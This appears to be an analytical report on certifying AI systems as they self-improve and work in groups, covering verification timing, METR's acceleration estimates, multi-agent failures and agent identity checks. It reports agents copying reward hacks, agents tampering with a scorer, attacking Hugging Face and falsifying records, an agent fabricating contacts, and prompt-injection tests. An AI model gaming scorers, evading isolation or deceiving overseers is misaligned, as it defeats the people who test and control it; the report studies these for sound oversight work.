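The first two steps are plausible, but the conclusion is hard to apply because the rates of improvement and verification have no common unit. A model's benchmark score may rise ten points in a quarter, but nobody can measure verification in those points. Equal rates also wouldn't be enough, because verification that started a year behind would stay a year behind.

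It would be easier to check a rule that nobody may use a new version for important work until assessors have finished with it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of a model depends partly on developers being ready, or obliged, to withhold it if they see signs of trouble. The rule about assessment would be stricter, since it would hold back every new version, even if nothing looked wrong.

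The third step, the Forum's claim that the system must slow down and that oversight need not hurry, is also doubtful. Verification can get faster without getting worse, for instance when testers automate work they used to do by hand. Delay can also do harm. If the purchasing agent is leaking suppliers' prices, making the repair wait for a full assessment would prolong the leak. An exception for urgent repairs would solve this, provided the developer couldn't use it to add new capabilities.

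### Who initiates a change that AI writes and a person approves

Standard 11 makes recursive self-improvement conditional on human authorisation and independent review. Version 1.2 places the detailed duties, such as disclosing objectives, on "the system". These duties should fall on the developer, since nobody can rely on an untrustworthy system to disclose its plans, or penalise it if it doesn't.

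The standard assumes we can tell who initiated a change. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the June 2026 article that prompted much of version 1.2, shows why this is difficult. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. An engineer sets a goal, Claude works out how to reach it and writes the code, another copy of Claude looks for bugs, and the engineer reviews the result. If the goal was "make training faster", the engineer initiated the project, but Claude may have thought of every change.

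Standard 11 probably counts the engineer's approval as human authorisation, so it would permit an almost fully automated process as long as someone kept clicking "approve". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, asks what regulators should count as AI-driven self-improvement. Defining it as whatever an AI initiates would be a poor choice, because a developer can always avoid that definition by having a person give the first instruction.

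A better question is whether the person who approves a change understands it well enough to refuse it. Engineers at Anthropic were merging eight times as much code per day in mid-2026 as in 2024. Even if they spent twice as long on review, each line would get only a quarter of the review time it got before. The company says that human review has become a bottleneck. Its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai failures, but the other two-thirds would have got past both people and the AI reviewer. Auditors could record how often reviewers reject changes and, as with judges, plant a few harmless errors to see whether they are caught.

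The Forum's standard requires the independent review to come "before deployment of recursive changes", but doesn't specify whether deployment includes internal use. If it means only release to customers, a company could use each new model internally to build the next, and go through several generations before any outsider had to review one. If it includes internal use, the standard is much stricter, because every promising version would have to wait for reviewers.

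### Working out the timing

A full AIWS assessment takes 16 weeks. Version 1.2 doesn't state how long re-verification takes after a change, or whether all the phases must be repeated. Suppose that they must, that every change voids the rating immediately, and that assessors start again the same day. A system that changes every *T* weeks is then certified for *T* − 16 weeks out of every *T*, so the share of time it spends certified is

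1 − 16/*T*, or zero if *T* is 16 or less.

If the system changes every 26 weeks, it is certified for 10 of them, or 38% of the time. If it changes every 16 weeks or faster, it is never certified. Faster assessments would help a great deal:

| Time between changes | 16-week assessment | 4-week assessment | 2-week assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 weeks | 69% | 92% | 96% |
| 26 weeks | 38% | 85% | 92% |
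| 16 weeks | Never certified | 75% | 88% |
| 12 weeks | Never certified | 67% | 83% |
| 4 weeks | Never certified | Never certified | 50% |
| 1 week | Never certified | Never certified | Never certified |

Frontier models already change this quickly. METR published its evaluation of Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and its evaluation of Mythos 5.1 twelve weeks later (METR, 2026). Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 is dated about ten weeks after that. If the company behind the purchasing agent had switched to each new model as it appeared, no 16-week assessment would have finished before the model it covered was replaced.

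METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.1 also shows the limits of a quick assessment. The evaluators had access to the model for ten working days and ran only a few tests of their own. They relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. This is much better than nothing, but a certifier who shortened the AIWS process to two weeks would probably have to rely on developers' information in the same way.

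A developer can avoid the gaps by keeping the certified version in use while assessors examine the next one. The hospital would then always have a certified agent, though one at least 16 weeks old. New versions could come out every four weeks if four teams of assessors worked in parallel. This would make sense for most commercial software. It doesn't work for an agent that changes itself while in use, because there is no finished version to hold back. It also doesn't restrict what a developer does with uncertified models internally.

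### How much AI is speeding up AI research

Anthropic's own evidence suggests that AI has greatly accelerated parts of AI development. The company asks each new model to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speedup of 4 times. Anthropic warns that these multiples depend on how inefficient the original program was and don't apply to real training runs. The comparison between models is therefore more informative than either speedup alone.

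Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that faster coding can increase the amount of code only so far if each piece also requires a fixed amount of other work. For example, if engineers used to spend half their time coding, even instant coding would only double their output. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that AI also speeds up the other work, or that engineers now write a lot of code that wouldn't have been worth writing before. Both are probably true. Anthropic says its staff use Claude to build tools and make repairs they would otherwise have skipped.

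People have kept more of an advantage in deciding what to do next. Anthropic asked models to suggest a next step at 129 moments chosen because a researcher had gone off track, a selection that favored the models. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. In 127 other cases, where the human's next step was a good one, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

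None of these tests measures how much faster AI as a whole is improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best attempt so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the report, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, examining internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

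The main public evidence is a combined index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

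If the estimate is right, a 12-month certificate now spans about as much progress as two years did before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that individual researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. The argument starts from the fact that better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power. For overall progress to double because of software alone, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms requires both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

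algorithmic progress ∝ (labour)^½ × (experimental compute)^½,

so with the same compute, labour has to increase by the square of the speedup, or about 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to roughly 10 because the easiest ideas go first.

These figures depend heavily on the assumed exponents. With compute unchanged, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast takes 6.3 times as much labour in Cotra's model, but only 4 times as much if the exponent on labour is two-thirds. Either way, assessors without similar help will fall further behind the people they assess. They can use AI too, but that creates a new dependence on AI developers. METR, for example, did much of its data analysis with free computing credits from Anthropic.

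### What the public could not see

Anthropic's redactions from METR's report included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up, which is a reasonable concern. But Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that OpenAI has described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers don't share information about it, and the information they most need to share is also the most valuable to rivals.

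METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose how far they depended on redacted evidence, so the report is more credible than a company's own summary. However, METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently, and the public can't tell. METR also reported that Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, and that one member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from the company. A second team with the same access, or a government body that could read the full version in confidence, would be a better safeguard than asking Anthropic to publish everything. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wants Congress to obtain the full report.

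Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how much undisclosed details can matter. As Cotra paraphrases it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. "About two" would have told readers more than the public statement did, though that statement was not exactly false.

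METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold. METR (2026) had also said that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research and relied on a weak staff survey.

On 9 November, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day, it announced that the company had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it based the announcement on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on current models. The two statements are compatible because the first is about a model and the second is about the company. But a buyer who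 had read only the report on the model would have missed the announcement about the company, which was more important.

### Thresholds for automated AI research

With a threshold, the developer sets a level of automation in advance and promises stronger safeguards when it reaches that level. This avoids the worst problem with the AIWS rule, because small changes don't trigger anything. The three leading developers have chosen quite different levels.

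The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with how the researchers worked in 2024. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it is a superhuman AI researcher, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, has one threshold for AI that has substantially accelerated progress compared with historical rates, and another for AI that can fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost.

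If outside evaluators found that AI had doubled the rate of progress at all three companies, Anthropic would have met its threshold. Google DeepMind would probably have met its first one, depending on what "substantially" means. OpenAI would be far short of the fivefold acceleration in its Critical threshold, although it could have reached its High threshold some time ago. A customer told that a developer was "below its threshold" would therefore learn little without knowing which threshold.

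The developers also write the thresholds and decide whether their systems have met them. Anthropic put three new versions of its policy into effect between late April and early July 2026, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the threshold for automated research among the changes. Some revisions are necessary, because a threshold from 2024 may turn out to measure the wrong thing. But a company close to a threshold should have to publish its results under both the old and new wording, so that outsiders can tell whether a different result reflects lower risk or just the revision.

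Acceleration is also a late signal, since it takes months of data to distinguish a faster trend from one unusually good model. Anthropic's threshold partly avoids this delay by including progress that the company expects. The warning then comes earlier but depends more on the company's judgment, so it is more important for someone outside the company to see the forecasts.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

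Medical regulators had to deal with changing AI systems before frontier developers did. A change in the law in December 2022 allowed the US Food and Drug Administration to approve a **predetermined change control plan** together with a medical device. Under the agency's 2024 guidance for devices that use AI, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their possible benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

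Suppose a program finds lung tumours in images from two brands of scanner. Its maker could get approval for a plan to add a third brand by retraining the program on new images. The plan would allow the maker to release the update only if the updated program finds at least as many tumours as before with no more false alarms. Teaching the program to recommend treatment would be a new use and need a new application.

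The EU AI Act has a similar rule. A high-risk system, such as one used in hiring, needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". If the system continues to learn after sale, changes don't count as substantial if the provider specified them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. The rule doesn't require a frontier developer to get approval before using one model to help train another.

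This approach would suit the purchasing agent. The certifier could allow monthly retraining on new supplier catalogues if the agent kept its existing tools and spending limit and made no more than one mistaken order in 1,000 on a test that the company hadn't seen. The agent could then change each month without losing its certificate, and the hospital would know what might change.

Open-ended improvement is harder because the developer wants discoveries that nobody has predicted. A list of permitted changes would either leave out most of the useful ones or be vague enough to permit anything. The assessor could instead approve limits and a procedure, but the choice of limit matters. For example, a cap on training compute would be easy to monitor but could have missed the acceleration at Anthropic, which METR says did not come from faster growth in compute.

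Limits on measured capability address the problem more directly. An assessor could approve a cycle of improvement as long as scores on agreed tests rose by no more than 5%. The assessor would also need to set a cumulative limit, because twenty 5% increases in a row would multiply the score by 2.7 (1.05²⁰). These limits would stop working if the tests could no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, and METR's experience with Mythos 5 suggests that this is a real problem.

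Forecasts could provide another check. Standard 11 already requires developers to document the capability gains they expect, and this would be more useful if someone compared them with the actual gains. A developer that repeatedly predicts its results to within a few points has shown some understanding of its own process, and could reasonably get approval for several cycles at once. If a model is much more capable than predicted, the approval should end, even if the model has reached no dangerous threshold. Experts' recent forecasts give some reason to keep approvals short. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

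Advance approval can therefore work for open-ended improvement in small steps, with a full assessment whenever the cumulative gain reaches the limit or the forecast fails. This arrangement would slow a developer whose models were improving quickly and unpredictably, which is when people most need time to check them. It would not help much against a developer that hid its best results, or a model that deliberately did badly on the tests.

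## Groups of agents: whether trust in the parts extends to the whole

A group of agents can do harm that none of their certificates covers, even if every agent's certificate is up to date. Standard 12 of the AIWS Trust Standards addresses this problem, on the premise that "a collection of individually trustworthy systems may produce collectively untrustworthy outcomes". The Boston Global Forum concludes that assessors must examine groups of systems as well as single ones.

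The premise may mean only that trustworthy agents can form an untrustworthy group. A single example proves this, such as the forty purchasing agents that cause a glove shortage by all ordering early. The premise may also mean that such failures are common or serious enough for groups to need their own assessment. A framework needs this stronger claim to justify the expense of assessing groups, and only evidence about how agents behave together can support it.

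The right remedy also depends on why a group fails. The glove case calls for assessing the group, because no single agent is at fault. In other cases, an agent behaves well alone but badly around other agents. That agent was less trustworthy than its certificate suggested, because the certifier left out a situation the agent would meet in use. Better tests of the single agent could fix this.

### How errors combine

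Suppose a hospital group processes invoices with a chain of twenty agents, each working from the previous one's output, and each agent gets its step right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and no agent corrects another's mistake, the chance that all twenty steps are right is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

The chain is therefore wrong almost one time in five, even though each agent is wrong only once in a hundred. The hospital would not learn this from the agents' certificates, even if all twenty were accurate.

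*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a Cooperative AI Foundation report by Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), describes an experiment that shows this kind of decay. The researchers had an AI model, GPT-3.5, rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles. After each rewrite, they used the new version to answer ten factual questions about the original article. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6% of the remaining facts each time. Current models would probably do better, and a rewrite for teenagers may leave out some facts on purpose. But small losses add up if nobody compares the result with the original.

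A check at the end of the invoice chain that found and repaired nine out of ten faulty results would raise the success rate from 82% to 98%. The hospital might use several agents for this check, hoping that one will catch what another misses. If three reviewers each miss 10% of errors and their mistakes are independent, all three miss an error only 0.1³ = 0.1% of the time. But the group still misses 10% if all three make the same mistakes, in which case the second and third reviewers add nothing.

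Even a small overlap in the errors reviewers miss matters. If 1% of errors are undetectable to all three reviewers, and their other mistakes are independent, all three miss about 1.1% of errors. That is eleven times as many as if all their mistakes were independent, and adding more reviewers of the same type could not bring the rate below 1%.

Three reviewers can therefore be anywhere from no better than one to a hundred times better, depending on how correlated their errors are. In a chain, however, correlated errors improve reliability. If all twenty agents failed on the same invoices and no others, the chain would succeed 99% of the time, because the failures would coincide instead of adding up. But agents with the same weaknesses are bad at noticing each other's mistakes, so using copies of one model throughout is still risky.

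Language models seem to have many weaknesses in common. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Models picking at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. The 60% figure is a good reason not to treat agreement between models as proof that they are right, but it doesn't show how often two models fail on the same question, which the hospital needs to know about its reviewers. An assessor can measure the overlap in their failures by giving all three reviewers the same planted errors and counting how many get past all of them.

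### Cheating that spreads between agents

These calculations treat an agent's error rate as fixed, but it can change drastically in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80% of which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. Agents were not allowed to write code just to pass the test, and had to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing a program that returned the wrong answer the test expected. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

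Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' code, which marked code as "accepted" if it passed the tests. Agents in teams cheated more often even when the record was empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Seeing a cheat had a larger effect. In one experiment, 44% of agents cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat, and 96% did when it contained one.

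Catching the cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% of agents still copied the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheats also cheated. One likely reason is that agents could see in the record that the cheat worked, whereas every honest solution had failed the test.

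Vaid tested how cheating spreads by planting one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Warnings from honest agents kept it to 12%. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated if the warning came before the system had marked the cheat, but 82% did if it came after the system had accepted it. The spread isn't inevitable, however. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

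One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This suggests that resistance to bad examples depends partly on the individual agent. A certifier could test for it with little effort by showing the agent a record with a planted cheat. Vaid also recommends that evaluators let models see other agents' graded work. The result may not hold for related models or other tasks, since Hu and colleagues, whom Vaid cites, found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

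All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results therefore show that cheating can spread quickly once it starts, but give little evidence of how often it would start in ordinary use.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, cheating started and spread, without anyone planting it, among agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the tens of thousands of agents isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board in about five days. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

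OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. These agents looked for another way to pass, and worked together to deceive or tamper with the automated scorer. METR concluded that the main motive for the attack was apparently to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

The group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about 10% of the assignments on the board. The agents also developed rules for working together, using terms such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "owner". Standard 12 forbids AI systems to create "autonomous governance structures" that bypass human command, and this arrangement seems to be a clear example.

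However, many of the agents were trying to cheat before they found the message board, so a good test of a single agent could have revealed the problem. The incident therefore doesn't show that trustworthy agents can form an untrustworthy group. It is better evidence that a group can be more capable, and therefore more dangerous, than tests of its members suggest. Assessors should also check that agents are isolated before relying on that isolation.

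The investigation was unusually detailed, but incomplete. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. This was far more than three people could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as "often-unreliable". Their data also lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record, though only on a small scale.

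The strong claim is therefore well supported for agents that see one another's work or can combine their abilities. Poor coordination is another reason to assess groups. According to a study that Reid and colleagues cite, it accounts for roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems, and tests of single agents would miss much of it. The case is weaker for simple arrangements, such as customer-service systems in which one agent passes a query to a specialist agent, along with everything the customer wrote, and only one agent is active at a time. For these systems, testing each agent and the handoff between them may be enough.

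### The six risks in Standard 12

The Boston Global Forum lists six risks that assessors "shall consider" but doesn't define them, so the definitions here are one reasonable interpretation. Most of the cases come from Reid and colleagues.

**Emergent coordination** occurs when agents begin to act together without being told to. In one experiment, populations of language models with no central control settled on shared conventions and developed strong collective biases.

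**Distributed decision-making** means that several agents each make part of a decision and none considers the whole. Suppose a contractor asks a company's chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent without a departure airport or fare class, and the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office. It buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport, even though the chatbot repeated the request accurately and the booking agent's assumptions are usually right.

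**Capability amplification** means a group can do things its members can't do alone. Hammond and colleagues warn that someone could split a cyberattack into steps and give each to a different model, including models that evaluators have judged safe in isolation. **Goal convergence** occurs when agents with different tasks start to pursue the same aim, as OpenAI's agents did when they turned to defeating the scorer.

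**Hidden cooperation** is hard to detect because it may not require any communication. After German petrol stations adopted pricing software, margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three competitors, although the programs had no explicit way to communicate. The programs were much simpler than today's agents, and each could learn from its rivals' prices that undercutting them was unprofitable.

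**Cascading failure** is the spread of one agent's error to others. AI Village is a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. One model, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked a Claude model to look up the list, Claude created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, while people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. The error spread even though the models came from different companies, which is a common remedy for correlated errors.

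Hammond and colleagues classify failures more systematically, according to the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when they should compete, as the petrol stations' software may have done. The report treats these failures separately from seven factors that can lead to them:

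- information that only some agents have
- network effects, where a small change in one part alters the whole
- selection pressures that favour bad behaviour
- feedback loops and other unstable dynamics
- difficulty making credible commitments
- goals or abilities that emerge only in the group
- new weaknesses in security.

This classification shows a gap in Standard 12. Several of the Forum's six risks concern agents that work together too well, and none is clearly about conflict. If two hospitals' agents kept outbidding each other for the same gloves, they could waste both budgets without any coordination, shared goal or hidden cooperation. An assessor who followed the list could easily miss this kind of conflict.

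A bigger problem is that the Forum gives no test, measure or threshold for any of the six risks, so an assessor could comply by writing a paragraph about each. The Forum does require monitoring for "autonomous agent coordination", which automatically triggers a reassessment, but owners often want their agents to coordinate. Hospitals, for example, might connect their purchasing agents to pool orders and get a discount.

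Vaid's experiments suggest that an assessor could measure how errors spread by planting a mistake in a group and counting how many other agents repeat it. The mistake will tend to spread if each instance leads to more than one other on average, and to die out if it leads to fewer than one. For capability amplification, the assessor could compare what the group achieves with what its best member achieves alone. For hidden cooperation, the assessor could run pricing agents in a simulated market and check whether they charge more than competing sellers would. The Forum would still have to decide which results are acceptable, but assessors could report measurements as well as their opinions.

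### What trust can rest on when agents have different owners

How much of this testing is possible depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance that all the interacting agents share.

| Setting | Example | What trust can rest on | What one organisation can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | A company's own help-desk agents | Provenance: the organisation knows where each agent came from and how it is set up | The whole group |
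| Federation | Buyers' and sellers' agents in a marketplace | Mediation: members follow agreed rules and use shared systems | Its own agents; the whole group only if others take part |
| Open environment | Agents that meet strangers' agents on the internet | Verification of specific claims, or nothing | Its own agents, against simulated opponents |

An organisation that owns every agent has the most control, but provenance is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it seems. Vaid knew which models were in the experiments and what instructions they had, and most of them still copied the cheat. Knowing where agents came from makes it possible to test the group properly, but the organisation still needs to run the test. An organisation's agents can also start dealing with outside agents without anyone there noticing. If a hospital builds a supplier portal for people to use, and a supplier lets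 its own agent fill in the forms, the hospital's agent is dealing with one that the hospital doesn't control.

In a federation, members can't inspect one another's agents, and even agents that exchange structured messages can misunderstand each other. One company's agent may take "deadline" to mean the day goods leave the warehouse, while another company's agent takes it to mean the day they arrive. Members can agree on definitions, test their agents together, and give the platform powers that no member has alone. For example, a marketplace could cap orders for gloves when demand suddenly jumps. A buyer then relies less on strangers' agents behaving well and more on the platform's ability to contain those that don't.

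In an open environment, a long record of good behaviour isn't enough to establish trust, since an agent can act honestly until the stakes are high and then defect. Its owner can also create many false identities to praise it. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people. Reid and colleagues therefore advise organisations to treat every unfamiliar agent as untrusted. Better ways to verify an agent's identity would help a hospital know whom it is dealing with, but it still wouldn't know how that agent will behave among many others.

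### What to certify, and who answers for the group

Certifying a group of agents as a whole is practical if one organisation owns them and rarely adds or replaces any. A marketplace with 40 different agents has 780 possible pairs and more than a trillion possible groups, which is too many to certify. A certificate for one mix of agents might also be out of date as soon as another agent joined.

Single agents and groups would be better assessed separately. The certificate for a single agent should cover how it behaves around other agents, including whether it copies a planted cheat or believes another agent's false claims. An organisation that runs several agents together should get an assessment of the whole system as it uses it. A marketplace operator should get an assessment of its rules and safeguards, after tests with many mixes of agents, some of them hostile. In an open environment,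 nobody could hold a certificate for the group, so only the single-agent certificate would be available.

Accountability is simple when the group has one owner, who should answer for any harm even if nobody can tell which agent caused it. When the agents have many owners, there may be no culprit, because harm can result from many individually reasonable actions with no decisive step. Reid and colleagues call this "diffuse causation". The law may then offer no remedy. Hammond and colleagues point out that liability often depends on someone having failed to take reasonable care, so if neither the developer nor the user should have expected the harm, both may escape liability.

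They suggest that joint and several liability could help allocate responsibility for harm involving several agents. Under this rule, an injured party can recover the full amount from any one of those responsible. But a court would first have to find that someone was responsible. In the glove case, each hospital ordered sensibly, and it would be unfair to make one of them pay for the whole shortage.

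The vendor is a better candidate. It sold the same agent to forty hospitals, so it could have foreseen that the copies would react alike, and it could have staggered their orders. If the agents came from forty vendors, the marketplace operator might be the only one able to see the pattern in time. A sensible rule would hold responsible whoever is best placed to notice and stop a group failure, and require the participants to name that party before their agents start trading. On the open internet there may be no such party, so owners should limit their agents' commitments there to what they can afford to lose.

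## Trust infrastructure: identity, attestation, registries and monitoring

**Trust infrastructure** is the shared means of issuing, checking and withdrawing identities, credentials, records and ratings for AI systems. For example, an AI agent's certificate is useful to a stranger only if they can check that it is genuine, belongs to that agent and has not been withdrawn. Trust infrastructure matters most when agents have different owners, because neither owner can inspect the other's agent.

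### One order, step by step

Suppose a hospital's AI purchasing agent asks a glove supplier's AI sales agent to send 5,000 boxes of gloves on credit. The supplier wants to know who issued the purchasing agent's identity, what the hospital has authorised it to do, which model and instructions it runs, and whether the hospital has withdrawn its credentials.

The identity check relies on public-key cryptography. The purchasing agent has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may see. It uses the private key to compute a signature for the order. The supplier can then use the public key to confirm that the signature came from the matching private key and that nobody has altered the order since.

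A valid signature shows only that the sender holds a particular key, and anyone can create a key pair. A **public-key certificate** is a short statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a particular organisation's agent until a given date. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) proposes that each organisation run its own certificate authority and that partners exchange their authorities' public keys before they trade. A supplier that receives an order from a hospital's agent then checks that the hospital's authority signed the certificate, that the certificate is still in date, and that the key it names matches the signature on the order. The people who set up the partnership still have to establish at the outset that the hospital is real.

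Next, the supplier checks the agent's authorisation. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) gives a sample authorisation from MolTrust, a Zurich company that runs an identity service for agents. The sample lets a shopping agent place orders but not open the shop's administration pages. The agent may spend up to 250,000 digital dollars per transaction and act up to 20 times an hour between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., but may not pass its authority on to another agent. The software refuses anything the authorisation does not expressly allow. These limits would still permit 240 orders a day worth up to $60 million, so a hospital would also want a cap on total spending.

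To find out what the agent is running, the supplier needs an **attestation**, which is a signed report from the computer that runs the agent. The hospital's authority lists the approved model and tools, along with a hash of the agent's standing instructions, a short value computed from the text that changes if even one word does. With each request, the computer reports the current model, tools and hash, and the supplier compares the report with the approved list. If someone has secretly replaced the model, the agent's key and certificate are still valid, but the report no longer matches the list.

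Credentials can also become unsafe before they expire. If the hospital discovers that someone has stolen the agent's private key, it can revoke the certificate, but this protects the supplier only if it checks for revocation before accepting an order. When the revocation service is down, the supplier must either risk rejecting a legitimate order or risk accepting a fraudulent one. MolTrust's software refuses in that case.

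An order that passes these checks must still comply with the supplier's own rules. Nguyen and Husain's software checks every database operation that follows a request and lets outside organisations read records but never change them. That suits the universities in their simulation, but it would stop the supplier's agent from recording the hospital's order. A supplier would need a narrower rule, such as one that allows new orders but no changes to prices. The software also keeps a signed log in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, so a later edit breaks the chain, but deleting the most recent entries would go unnoticed because the remaining chain is still intact.

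Not every transaction needs all of this. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry group behind passkeys, sets out three requirements for purchases by agents: a verifiable identity, limits set by a person, and the ability to trace every action to someone who can withdraw the agent's authority. They do not include knowing which model the agent runs. That is reasonable for ordinary purchases, because a supplier has little reason to care which model placed an order if the customer must pay for whatever its agent orders. The model matters more if the agent will see confidential prices or patients' records.

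### How many attacks the checks stopped

Nguyen and Husain tested their design in a simulated federation of eight organisations, each with five agents doing the work of university offices such as admissions and financial aid. The federation used six software frameworks, but the attack tests involved only two of the organisations. The researchers tried 14 attacks on agents running five different language models, with 75 planned trials per attack, and a panel of models judged whether each attempt had failed. The share of attempts that failed rose from 43% without the checks to 84% with all of them switched on. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often as they did without the checks, which took about 174 microseconds per request.

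| Attack | Stopped without the checks | Stopped with all the checks |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider with no credentials asks for a student's grades | 20% | 100% |
| Someone secretly replaces the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone alters the agent's standing instructions | 27% | 100% |
| Someone resubmits an approval that was already processed | 15% | 75% |
| One organisation tells another to change its records | 15% | 71% |
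| Someone hides instructions in data the agent reads | 51% | 52% |
| A request combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |

Without the checks, two models never resisted the hidden instructions, while another resisted them 93% of the time. The tested models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were well behind the frontier, so current agents might resist more attacks unaided. But greater resistance to attacks wouldn't help detect a replaced model. In the tests, the replacement performed its assigned task, and only the attestation check detected it.

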